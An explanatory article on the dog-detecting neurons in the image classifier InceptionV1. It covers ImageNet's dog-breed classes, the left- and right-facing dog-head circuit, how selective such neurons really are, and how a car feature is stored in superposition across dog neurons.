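# Dog detectors in the image-recognition network InceptionV1

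## InceptionV1, ImageNet's dog classes and the dog neurons

Dog detectors are units inside an image-recognition network that become active when a picture shows a dog or part of one, such as an eye, a snout or a patch of fur. InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, contains many of them. Google researchers built the network in 2014 and trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to sort images into 1,000 classes, more than a tenth of which are dog breeds. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described the dog detectors after a long study of the network at OpenAI, and attributed them to the classes the network has to tell apart. If they are right, the dog detectors are a clear example of a dataset's contents determining what a network learns.

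### From pixels to class scores

InceptionV1 is a convolutional neural network (CNN). Its input is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across this grid. At every position a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs zero if the total is negative. For filter *j* at position *p*:

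a_j(p) = max(0, b_j + Σ_i Σ_d w_ij(d) · x_i(p + d))

Here x_i is the *i*-th map of numbers in the layer below, *d* runs over the filter's window, the w_ij(d) are the weights and b_j is the constant. Activity in the layer below excites the filter where the weight is positive and inhibits it where the weight is negative. The output is a new map, or channel, which shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. Researchers who study InceptionV1 usually treat a whole channel as one neuron, because the same detector operates at every position. The label 4b:409 means channel 409 of layer mixed4b.

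Later layers apply the same operation to the maps of earlier ones, so their filters cover more of the image and can respond to arrangements of simpler patterns. Finally, the network averages each channel over the image and forms 1,000 weighted sums of the averages, one score z_k per class. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_l exp(z_l). Training adjusts all the weights to lower −ln p for the correct class of each photograph. This procedure doesn't specify eyes or snouts as things to detect. Detectors for them presumably emerge because they help to lower −ln p.

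InceptionV1 starts with three ordinary convolutional layers, followed by nine "mixed" layers (3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b). Each mixed layer splits into four parallel branches that take the same input. One branch applies filters that cover a single position. Two others reduce the input to a small number of channels, then apply filters three or five positions wide. The last takes the maximum over each small neighbourhood, then applies a single-position filter. The layer stacks the four outputs and passes them on. The branches matter for interpreting neurons because, according to an article on InceptionV1 in the online journal Distill, neurons fall into coherent groups by branch.

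Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of the layer's neurons. A feature often corresponds to a single neuron, and most of what they report about dogs concerns single neurons.

### How ImageNet came to hold so many dogs

ImageNet organises its photographs using WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The yearly recognition contest built on it uses only 1,000 of these categories, according to the organisers' history of the contest, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The training set in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. No class may be an ancestor of another in the hierarchy. A list of classes that includes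 "beagle" therefore cannot also include "dog", so a network trained on those classes is never rewarded for labelling an image simply "dog".

In the contest's first year, 2010, the organisers drew categories at random and removed the obscure ones. In 2011 they changed 321 categories, dropping some that have no clear outline to draw a box around, such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions than earlier benchmarks had allowed. PASCAL VOC, the older contest on which they modelled theirs, had a single "dog" class among its 20 classes.

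The number of dog breeds in the set is slightly unclear, but the class list settles most of the confusion. WekaDeeplearning4j's *IMAGENET 1000 Class List*, which numbers the classes from zero, has 118 domestic breeds in an unbroken run from Chihuahua (151) to Mexican hairless (268). The next twelve entries are wolves, foxes, a coyote, a dingo, a dhole, an African hunting dog and a hyena. They bring the total to 130, which matches the number of "canine" categories in the workshop slides by Deng, Berg and colleagues (2012), *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*.

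The organisers of the ImageNet challenge, Russakovsky and colleagues, write that the main classification set contains "120 different breeds of dogs". A side contest in 2012, in which entrants had to name the breed of a dog whose position they already knew, also had 120 classes. Deng and colleagues list the African hunting dog and the dhole among the easiest "dogs" in that contest, but both are wild species, so at most 118 of the 120 can have been breeds. The organisers cite the Stanford Dogs dataset as the source for the task. This does not quite fit with *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*, in which Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues state that they took all of the dataset's 120 classes from under *Canis familiaris*, the domestic dog.

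Sources that give "a hundred" dog classes are rounding. ImageNet (2012) advertised the side contest with both "100+ dog categories" and "120 dog sub-classes" on the same page, and Olah and colleagues wrote of "a hundred different species of dogs", meaning breeds. The best figure for the set InceptionV1 trained on is 118. Since 90 breeds were added in 2012, only about 28 of the 118 can have been included before then.

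Dogs make up 11.8% of the classes. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) count 410 classes of organisms, so more than one in four of these is a dog breed. All birds together have 59 classes, and domestic cats have five.

The training objective shows why this might matter inside the network. A network that has learned nothing and gives every class the same probability has a penalty of ln 1000, or about 6.9, on any photograph. If it can recognise a dog perfectly but has no idea of the breed, and spreads its probability evenly over the 118 dog classes, its penalty on dog photographs falls only to ln 118, about 4.8. More than two thirds of the possible reduction on those photographs therefore comes from telling breeds apart. For domestic cats, which have five classes, the same reasoning leaves a penalty of ln 5, about 1.6. Learning fine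 detail can thus reduce the penalty far more for dogs than for cats, although the calculation does not show how many neurons that detail should take.

Dog breeds are also hard to tell apart. Khosla and colleagues point out that basset hounds and bloodhounds have similar faces but differ in colour, while the Japanese spaniel and the papillon share their colours but differ in the face. A detector for face shape alone would fail on the first pair, and one for coat colour alone would fail on the second. People also struggle with these distinctions. When Russakovsky and colleagues compared trained annotators with the contest's algorithms, the better annotator beat GoogLeNet by only about 1.7 percentage points. One kind of human mistake was ruling out "kelpie" for a brown dog because all the sample pictures showed black ones. Much later classifiers still have this problem. Across 962 models, Peychev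 and colleagues found that confusions between closely similar classes explained up to 88% of the remaining errors on organisms, compared with up to 50% on artifacts.

### Two ways of reading a neuron

Claims that a neuron detects dogs rest mainly on feature visualization and dataset examples. Feature visualization starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the neuron's activation, until the image activates the neuron strongly. Dataset examples are real photographs chosen because they activate the neuron strongly, or sometimes only moderately.

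Optimised images and photographs compensate for each other's weaknesses. Everything in an optimised image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the image establishes a causal link that photographs cannot. But it shows one way of exciting the neuron and may leave out others, and it can look unlike anything real. *Zoom In* describes its visualization of one dog-head unit as having an impossible geometry. Photographs show how the neuron responds to real images and can expose a second, unrelated trigger, but they don't establish which property of the photograph makes the neuron fire.

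In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk from 2020, Olah considered what neuron 4b:409 detects. The photographs that excite it show dog heads, but they could also excite a snout detector with a wide field of view, or a detector for some fur texture found only on heads. The optimised image favours the simpler explanation, that the neuron detects dog heads, because it contains snout, eyes and fur in a global arrangement. Olah concluded only that the neuron responds to "something more like a dog head". The alternatives were worth considering because a sceptical literature holds that such networks respond mostly to texture and local structure.

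Dataset examples call for extra care with dogs because they usually come from ImageNet, which contains many dogs. Its validation set has 50 photographs per class, and 5,900 of the 50,000 are labelled with a dog breed. A neuron that responds loosely to any furry face will therefore have plenty of dogs among its top photographs. The optimised image helps here because it does not draw on the photographs directly.

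Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence for detectors of a simple feature, the curve, including tests with artificial images and rotated photographs and a reconstruction of the detector by hand. They consider the two basic methods already a strong argument for a dog-head unit, and suggest rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from many angles as a further test. They concede that several of the other methods become laborious for features this complex. The dog neurons have therefore been tested less thoroughly than the curve detectors. The head detectors are a partial exception, because the team traced their wiring back through separate neurons for left-facing and right-facing heads.

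### Dogs from layer to layer

The first hint of dog detection appears in 3b, the fifth layer of the network, where some neurons respond to fur that parts like the hair on a person's head. They build on cruder fur detectors in 3a, which the weights between the two layers arrange so that the strands converge. The OpenAI team remarked in passing that this arrangement was probably specific to ImageNet's focus on dogs, but did not test the idea. ImageNet also has classes for cats, bears and monkeys, which have fur too, so dogs may not be the whole reason. Layer 3b also contains early, crude detectors for very small heads.

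Recognisable parts of animals appear from layer 4a onwards. The appendix to *Feature Visualization*, an article that explains the method, shows the neurons of every mixed layer, with captions for a few. Layer 4a comes just after a step that shrinks the maps, and one of its captioned neurons responds to dog eyes. The head detector 4b:409 is in the next layer. Layer 4c has a neuron for dogs on leashes, and its image is one of those that are clearer when the optimisation targets the neuron at a single position instead of across the whole map. Layer 4d has neurons for dog snouts, primates, snake heads and restaurant dishes.

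The leash neuron does not quite fit the idea that dog neurons exist to tell breeds apart, because any dog can wear a leash, whereas snouts and ears vary from breed to breed. A leash does indicate that the animal is a dog rather than, say, a wolf or a fox. The neuron may also reflect how people photograph dogs. Khosla and colleagues note that a large proportion of their pictures, which they took from ImageNet, include humans and man-made surroundings. Some dog neurons may therefore owe more to what the photographs contain than to the distinctions between the labels.

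After 4d the neurons become harder to interpret. Many in 4e distinguish particular animal species, while others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things at once. In 5a the optimised images are hard to interpret even when the neuron's subject is quite specific, and in 5b they are mostly collages with no evident meaning. The method therefore works worst in the last layers, which feed the class scores and so are the most natural place for detectors of individual breeds.

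### What the OpenAI team claimed

Olah and colleagues observe that a large part of an ImageNet model's task is telling animals apart, especially dogs. They therefore find it unsurprising that the model devotes "a large number of neurons" to dogs and their parts, such as heads. The observation that InceptionV1 has many such neurons deserves weight because it comes from people who had spent thousands of hours looking at individual neurons. Their explanation, that the network developed these neurons because it had to distinguish so many dogs, is an inference from the list of classes. The passage does not compare InceptionV1 with a network that had fewer dogs to learn.

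Neither *Zoom In* nor Olah's talk gives the number of dog neurons in the whole network or in any layer, and the most precise description available is "a large number". In the *Feature Visualization* appendix, three of the 24 captioned neurons in layers 4a to 5a concern dogs, but this small sample is not random and can't replace a count.

Counting the dog neurons would have been difficult in 2020. Olah put the network at about 10,000 neurons and said that the team understood some 3,000 of them quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision. The team's catalogue of early vision covers the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers, ending with 3b. If the 80% refers to those layers, they account for roughly 850 of the 3,000. The team would then have understood about 2,150 of the remaining 9,000 or so, or about a quarter. Nearly all the dog neurons described so far are in these later, less understood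 layers. The statement that dog detectors "dominate" InceptionV1 may therefore be correct, but it is an impression rather than a measurement.

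## The circuit for dog heads facing left and right

Olah and colleagues use the term "circuit" for a set of features in successive layers and the weights that connect them. The dog-head detectors and their connections are one example. Two neurons can respond to the same photographs for different reasons, and the weights help show why each one responds.

### Reading the weight between two neurons

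The weights w_ij(d) from a neuron *i* to a neuron *j* in the next layer form a small grid, with one weight for each offset *d*. A positive weight one place to the left of the centre means that activity of neuron *i* one position to the left excites neuron *j*. For example, in the grid from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation, the positive weights form the shape of the curve.

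The numbers mean little to someone who doesn't know what the two neurons respond to. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) therefore labels each neuron with its feature visualization, much as a programmer reverse-engineering a compiled program names its variables. A reader can then interpret a grid as a statement such as "a left-facing head, slightly to the right of here, excites this neuron". Any mistake about what a neuron detects carries over to every statement that includes that neuron.

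The branches with wider filters first reduce the number of channels, so no single weight there connects the two neurons of interest. The team multiplies the two sets of weights together, which ignores the step between them that sets negative totals to zero. Voss and colleagues warn that multiplying weights across layers can hide a connection completely. They give the example of a neuron that responds to a boundary with fine texture on either side. Fine texture in a given place excites the neuron through one intermediate detector and inhibits it through another, so the multiplied weights nearly cancel even though the texture matters in both cases. A neuron that combines left-facing and right-facing heads has the same structure, so its weights are safer to read one mixed layer at a time.

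The team also looks mainly at the largest weights. Each neuron has many small ones, and Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much these matter.

### Two mirrored pathways

The dog-head circuit spans four layers, from 3b to 4c. The diagram by Olah and colleagues links to 14 neurons: two in 3b, four in 4a, six in 4b and two in 4c. Over three layers, separate neurons detect heads facing left and heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step, so a small difference in the evidence for the two directions grows through the network.

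Two neurons in 4b, 429 and 443, respond to a head together with a neck. When an animal faces left, its head is to the left of its neck, and the weights match this layout, so the head excites each neuron only from the correct side.

Other neurons respond to a head facing in either direction. One of them appears to be 4b:418, which the team's diagram connects to four neurons in 4a. The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately and then combines them, which Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases". Left-facing heads excite the neuron in a region that extends a little to the right of the centre, and right-facing heads in a region that extends a little to the left, so that the snout falls at the same point in both cases.

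The team returned to this step in a later article. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, show that the weights from the left-facing heads are roughly a mirror image of those from the right-facing heads. If L and R are the maps of left-facing and right-facing heads, the combined neuron computes approximately

a(p) = max(0, b + Σ_d [w_L(d) · L(p + d) + w_R(d) · R(p + d)]), where w_R(dx, dy) ≈ w_L(−dx, dy).

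Mirroring the photograph swaps the two maps and flips them horizontally, so the two terms in the sum change places and the total stays about the same. This explains why the neuron can respond about equally to heads facing left and right. The team's term for this, "pose-invariant", is broader than what the mirrored weights explain, because they don't show how the neuron responds to a dog seen from behind or from above.

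Olah and colleagues add that the mutual inhibition makes the circuit behave partly like XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In a simplified version with inputs L and R, the left pathway outputs max(0, L − cR), the right pathway outputs max(0, R − cL), and the final neuron adds them. With L = 1 and R = 0, the result is 1. With both equal to 1, the result is 2 if there is no inhibition (c = 0), 0.5 if c = 0.75, and 0 if c = 1. Only c = 1 gives a true XOR. Weaker inhibition gives contradictory evidence less weight, which is sensible because a single head can't face both ways. Two dogs facing each other in different parts of the picture need not cancel out, since each neuron covers only part of the image.

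A much simpler design would be a neuron with positive weights for eyes, fur and snout anywhere in its window. It would respond to heads facing either way without separate pathways, but also to the same parts in an impossible arrangement. The team was "somewhat surprised" that training produced the more elaborate solution. In a note, they say that parts of heads also influence the later head detectors by more direct routes that bypass the left and right pathways. The network may therefore use something like the simpler design as well, but the team doesn't estimate how much each route contributes.

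The mirrored layout probably has more to do with the fact that most things can face either way in a photograph than with the number of dog breeds. Horizontally flipped pairs are common in InceptionV1's middle layers, and Olah and colleagues give S-curves, dog snouts and people standing beside animals as examples. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found features in 4b for animals in general facing left and right. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* reports that networks trained to recognise objects come to respond similarly to the left and right profiles of faces. The number of breeds is more likely to explain another kind of pair that Olah and colleagues mention, short-snouted and long-snouted versions of the same dog-head feature, because snout length helps to tell breeds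 apart.

### The evidence for a head detector that ignores direction

The evidence for the pose-invariant detector starts with its optimised image and a selection of photographs that activate it. Olah and colleagues say the photographs confirm their interpretation of the image, but they don't say how many of the neuron's top photographs show dogs or what it responds to at lower levels. Later work on simpler features was more systematic. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) divided each feature's range of activation into ten equal intervals and drew photographs at random from each, because the top examples alone can mislead. In its own article on *curve detectors*, the team also sorted photographs by activation level, and concluded that any second function of those neurons would have to be rare. A similar check on the head detector would show whether cats or bears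 activate it moderately.

The 3D model suggested by Olah and colleagues would test the claim of invariance directly, because only the angle would change between pictures. *Zoom In* gives no measurements from such a test.

They published more about the weights, including diagrams of how the connections vary with position for the head-with-neck neurons and for the step that combines the two directions. The later article adds the flipped weights. The weights are stronger evidence than the photographs, because a neuron that responded only to fur texture would not need weights that distinguish one side of a neck from the other. But the diagrams show selected connections, and they rely on the team's interpretation of the neurons at both ends of each connection.

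Removing part of the circuit is the most direct test of whether the network uses it. In his 2020 talk, Olah reported that dropping the right-facing head-and-neck detector "causes animals facing right to be misclassified". If so, the more direct routes don't fully make up for the loss. The slide's text gives this result in one line, without the number of photographs, the share misclassified, the labels the network chose instead or any results for left-facing animals. Running the same photographs in both orientations would show whether the removal damaged one pathway or the network as a whole. Olah also wrote "animals", not "dogs", so the neuron may help to recognise other species too.

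*Zoom In* promised a future article that would analyse the circuit in depth and test the theory by editing the weights. The article on equivariance covers the dog heads only briefly. Five years later, *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) still described the results on how InceptionV1 builds invariance as limited.

### Hit rates and false alarms

A neuron that responds most strongly to dog heads may still respond fairly strongly to many other things. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that, without further assumptions about a neuron, the inputs that produce its strongest and weakest responses don't allow reliable predictions about its response to other images. They also made optimised images for InceptionV1's 1,000 output classes and compared the activity these produced with that from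 real photographs. In the first two thirds of the network's layers, the activity from an optimised image resembled that from photographs of its own class about as little as that from photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues did not test images optimised for neurons in the middle of the network, so the finding doesn't show that the image optimised for the dog-head neuron is misleading.

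Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, measured how well individual neurons pick out one kind of object. Most of their work concerned AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier, and used the 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly. One of its neurons seemed to detect Monarch butterflies, and the verdict on it depends heavily on the measure:

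| Measure | What it means | Result for the "Monarch" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 most activating photographs that belong to the class | 0.98 |
| Class-conditional mean activation selectivity | Mean activation for the class minus the mean for all other photographs, divided by the sum of the two | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | Hit rate minus the share of other photographs above the threshold, at the best threshold | 0.82 |
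| False alarms at that threshold | Share of photographs above the threshold that belong to other classes | Over 99% |
| Hit rate for a strict threshold | Share of Monarchs among the 60 most activating photographs | 5% (59 of 1,241) |

An earlier study required a precision above 0.75 for a neuron to count as an object detector, and this neuron meets that standard. Yet 72 of the Monarch photographs did not activate it at all. On another strict test, the best AlexNet neuron ranked only 8% of the photographs in its class above every photograph from other classes.

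Gale and colleagues also tested InceptionV1, but not its dog neurons. They chose 25 neurons in layer 4e that earlier researchers had labelled as bus detectors because the regions where they were active overlapped with labelled buses. The test set had 100 photographs from each class, including 300 of buses. All 25 responded more strongly on average to buses than to other things, but none had a precision above 0.58, measured this time on the 100 photographs that activated each neuron most. For the neuron with the greatest overlap, none of those photographs showed a bus, although its mean activation was 72.5 for buses and 22.8 for everything else.

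The closest they found to a dog neuron was in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Everyone who judged its optimised images agreed that they showed dogs, and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever. But the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor". A neuron that looks like a dog detector may therefore respond more strongly, on average, to another class, although this example comes from a different network than InceptionV1.

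The false-alarm rate of over 99% partly reflects how rare Monarchs are among the photographs. An informedness of 0.82 means that at most 18% of the other photographs exceed the threshold, but 18% of about 720,000 is still about 130,000, far more than the 1,241 Monarchs. Any test for one class in a thousand has this problem. Suppose a neuron responds to 95% of the photographs it should and 5% of those it shouldn't. If its target is a single breed, about 98% of its responses are false alarms. If its target is dogs in general, which make up 11.8% of the classes, the share falls to about 28%. A general dog-head neuron would therefore score much worse as a detector of beagles than as a detector of dogs.

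Even an unreliable neuron can help the network recognise dogs, because the class scores add up evidence from many neurons. Suppose a neuron is active for 80% of dog photographs and 20% of other photographs. When it fires, the chance that the photograph shows a dog rises from 11.8% to only about 35%, so most of the photographs that activate it don't show dogs. If three such neurons fire and their errors are independent, the chance is about 90%. The errors of real neurons for eyes, snouts and fur probably overlap, which would reduce the gain. Gale and colleagues accept that neurons can contribute in this way. They cite an experiment in which removing the most selective neurons tended to harm recognition of the corresponding categories more than others, but they don't think this justifies calling the neurons object detectors. They suggest, as one reasonable standard, that an object detector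 should have some threshold that gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms.

Neither *Zoom In* nor Olah's talk gives the figures needed to apply that standard to the dog-head neurons. The criticism least affects the claims about mirrored weights, mutual inhibition and heads on the correct side of the neck, because they concern the connections and don't require any neuron to respond only to dogs. The reported effect of removing the head-and-neck neuron is also compatible with a high rate of false alarms. The claim that the final neurons detect dog heads specifically, rather than furry animal heads in general, is much less secure. ImageNet's validation photographs would be enough to test it.

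## A car feature stored in dog neurons

Some neurons in InceptionV1 are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues argue that it does not detect a subtle resemblance between cats and cars, because the image optimised to activate it contains whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Polysemantic neurons make weights much harder to interpret, because the weights between two neurons with five meanings each stand for 25 possible connections. Dog neurons are also polysemantic, and the best-known case involves cars.

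Layer 4c contains a neuron that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and car windows at the top. The next layer, 4d, spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, rather than refining it in a dedicated car neuron. Three of these neurons are 4d:241, 4d:277 and 4d:417.

Layer 4c has a neuron for cars alone, so the network has already separated cars from dogs before 4d mixes them. If no layer had such a neuron, the network might be unable to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues conclude from this order that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". They call the phenomenon superposition, in which a layer stores features across shared neurons and so can represent more features than it has neurons. On their account, this saves neurons for more important tasks and works as long as cars and dogs don't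 appear together.

The published evidence for this case is thin. *Zoom In* doesn't report how strongly a car excites the dog neurons, or show that a later layer recovers the car. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) point out in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* that the diagram of the car neuron's inputs leaves out all but a selected set of connections, and they ask how much of the neuron's behaviour those connections preserve.

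### How a later neuron could recover the car

An invented example shows how sharing can work. Suppose a car adds 0.6 to each of three dog neurons, A, B and C, while each of three dog features adds 1.0 to just one of them. A neuron in a later layer sums the three neurons' values, subtracts 1.2 and sets negative results to zero.

| In the picture | A | B | C | Sum | Output of the later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
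| A car | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| One dog feature | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Two dog features | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 (false) |
| A car and one dog feature | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

Three neurons now hold four features, and the later neuron distinguishes a car from a single dog feature. Another neuron could recover the dog feature by subtracting 0.6 from A, which gives 0 for a car and 0.4 for the dog feature.

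When a car and a dog feature appear together, the later neuron correctly detects the car, but its output is more than two and a half times as high as for a car alone. Two dog features without a car are a more serious problem, because the output of 0.8 signals a car that isn't there. If A, B and C detected eyes, snouts and fur, this would happen in almost every photograph of a dog's face. The dog features that share neurons with the car must therefore also rarely appear together, as with short and long snouts, or other dog neurons must inhibit the later neuron. Olah and colleagues mention only the condition that cars and dogs rarely appear together.

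Spreading the car over more neurons reduces the interference. The cosine of the angle between two features' directions measures their overlap, which is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. A feature spread evenly over *n* neurons has an overlap of 1/√n with a feature that uses just one of them. That is 0.58 for three neurons and 0.1 for a hundred. A layer of *n* neurons can hold at most *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*.

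### Whether the mixing saves space

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller example to show when sharing helps. Two features are each present with probability *p*, independently of each other, and a single number h = f₁ − f₂ stores both. Taking max(0, h) and max(0, −h) recovers the features unless both are present, which happens with probability p². The expected squared error, summed over both features, is therefore 2p². Storing only one feature and treating the other as always absent gives an error of *p*, so sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half. At p = 0.01, the errors are 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without. Setting negative values to zero is essential, because a linear readout can explain at most half of each feature's variation.

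Sharing can therefore save space, but neurons can also become mixed when there is plenty of space. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on small models with enough room to give every feature its own dimension. Random starting weights sometimes associated several features with the same neuron, and training didn't separate them. The pure car neuron in 4c doesn't rule this out for InceptionV1, because the weights into 4d had their own random start. That neuron shows that the network could separate cars from dogs, but not that mixing them saved neurons. Retraining the network with a wider 4d would be a better test. If the car feature then got its own neuron, lack of space would be the more likely explanation.

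Hamblin and colleagues tested another alternative, that a mixed neuron detects one hidden property common to all its triggers. They studied a neuron in a version of AlexNet that responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. For each kind of image, they kept only the connections that mattered most to the neuron's response. The connections that preserved the response to terriers did not preserve the response to cylinders, and vice versa. The two sets were similar in the first layer and diverged after it. When they instead split the images into two random halves, each with terriers and cylinders, the connections kept for one half also worked for the other. This is good evidence that the neuron combines two separate computations. They found the same for a neuron that responds to monkey faces and written text, but did not test the dog neurons in 4d.

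### What frequency and importance predict

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how features compete for space in networks small enough to inspect completely. Their basic model compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx, then reconstructs the original as x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b). Training minimises Σ_i I_i(x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature *i*. If W_i is the direction that stores feature *i*, and Ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length one, the feature's share of a dimension is

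D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)².

A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1. Two features stored in opposite directions have D = ½ each, and a feature that the model doesn't store has D = 0.

In one experiment, the model had 20 features and five dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it stored the five most important and dropped the others. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them by sharing dimensions, starting with the less important ones. In another experiment, five equally important features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon when each was active 5% of the time. Making one feature more frequent pushed the others away from it. As it became rarer, the others moved closer, until the model stopped storing it.

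Applied to ImageNet, these results suggest that features common to most breeds, such as snouts, should get a lot of space because they are active often and help with many labels. A detail found in only one breed helps with about one photograph in a thousand, and should share space or be dropped. About ten classes are cars, so a general car feature should be active more often than a single-breed feature but much less often than a general dog feature, which makes it a plausible candidate for sharing space.

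Frequent features tend to push others away, so frequency alone doesn't explain why the car feature shares neurons with dog features. Elhage and colleagues found that it also matters which features occur together. Their models keep features that occur together nearly perpendicular where there is room, and let features that never occur together overlap. They imagine an image classifier with one bundle of features for animals (fur, ears, eyes) and another for buildings (corners, windows, doors). In an experiment with two bundles of three features and only three dimensions, training often placed each feature directly opposite one from the other bundle. With cars in place of buildings, this resembles what Olah and colleagues describe in 4d. The car feature may also overlap with dogs simply because 4d has so many dog neurons for a feature to be spread over.

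This is a loose application of the theory, because the toy models reconstruct their inputs, whereas InceptionV1 classifies images, and nobody assigns its features an importance in advance. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later work also complicates their account of features that occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small models to store which words occur in passages of internet text. They found that the representations of words that often occur together can overlap helpfully, because each one's activity supports the other. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes overlap that reflects a relationship between features from incidental overlap between features that rarely occur together. Cars and dogs would be an incidental case. Snouts and fur could overlap because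 they are related, so a single dog neuron might hold parts of several dog features as well as part of a car feature.

### Counting features instead of neurons

The number of dog neurons can therefore differ from the number of dog features. In the invented example, each of the three neurons reaches 1.0 for a dog feature and 0.6 for a car. Anyone who labelled them from their top photographs would count three dog neurons and no car neuron, and would miss the car feature. A dog feature could also be missed if it were spread over neurons that mainly respond to something else. Shi and colleagues point out more generally that a list of neuron labels doesn't establish how many features a layer holds or how they overlap. This also applies to labels that a program assigns by comparing a neuron's active region with labelled objects.

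A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to recover the features themselves. As *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains, it turns a layer's activity x into a longer list of feature strengths z = max(0, W_enc x + b), most of which should be zero. It rebuilds the activity as a sum of learned directions, x̂ = Σ_i z_i d_i. Training minimises |x − x̂|² + λΣ_i|z_i|, so using a feature lowers the total only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than the penalty on its strength.

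The penalty can separate the car from the dogs in the invented example. A car produces the activity (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). The autoencoder could rebuild this exactly from the three dog directions, with strengths that add up to 1.8. A single direction of length one that points equally along all three neurons would need a strength of only 0.6√3, or about 1.04. If cars are frequent enough in the training data and the autoencoder has a spare feature, it should learn this direction.

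In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the network's first five layers. One neuron in layer 3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary feature and a separate feature for the edge of fur. The autoencoder also split another neuron, which responds to curves in two orientations, into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. The leftover feature became weaker as Gorton raised the sparsity penalty λ, which suggests it was at least partly an artifact of the autoencoder.

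Gorton's work on the last layer, 5b, is more preliminary. According to Bozoukov, Gorton found interpretable features among polysemantic neurons, and a circuit from 5a to 5b. If the layer's features are interpretable even though most of its neurons aren't, there may be dog detectors in 5b that can't be found by looking at one neuron at a time.

### Animal features in layers 4a to 4e

Bozoukov trained sparse autoencoders on layers 4a to 4e, where most of the known dog neurons are. Each had 16 times as many features as the layer had neurons. The autoencoders kept the 32 strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. Bozoukov trained each one on about a billion sets of activations, taken from the ten positions with the strongest activity in each ImageNet photograph. Using only these positions avoids unnecessary computation on backgrounds, but it may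 miss features that are only ever weakly active.

The autoencoders covered whole layers because Gorton had found that many features spread across InceptionV1's parallel branches. But Bozoukov found that from layer 4b onwards, the branches with 5×5 filters specialise in animals. The features in 4b mostly respond to animals in particular poses or positions, such as facing left. Layer 4c mixes these with more general animal features, and the features in 4d and 4e tend to be specific to a species.

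It is hard to judge how specialised the 5×5 branch is. The branch has about an eighth of the neurons in layer 4d, but accounts for roughly 40% to 60% of the "norm" of features of animal parts. "Norm" normally means the length of a feature's direction. Lengths combine as the square root of a sum of squares, so a feature spread evenly over the layer would already have about 35% (√⅛) of its length in the branch. If "norm" has that meaning here, 60% is clearly more than an even spread would give, but 40% is only slightly more.

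Bozoukov also traced a path through three layers. Features for left-facing and right-facing animals in 4b lead to one for animal faces in 4c, which leads to three features in 4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dog legs. To find each link, Bozoukov removed the activity most closely related to a feature, found the activity in the next layer that changed most, and matched it to the nearest feature there. The path combines left-facing and right-facing features much as the dog-head circuit does. However, its earlier features are for animals in general, and features specific to dogs appear only in 4d, whereas Olah and colleagues identify dog-head neurons in 4b. Some of those neurons may respond to animal heads more broadly, or Bozoukov may have picked out different features.

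The study can't settle this because it presents selected examples, not a full taxonomy of the features. One path doesn't show how typical such paths are. The descriptions are also not entirely consistent, as Bozoukov describes the 4c feature in the text as detecting animals near the bottom of the image, not faces. Bozoukov also doesn't say how many of the features concern dogs.

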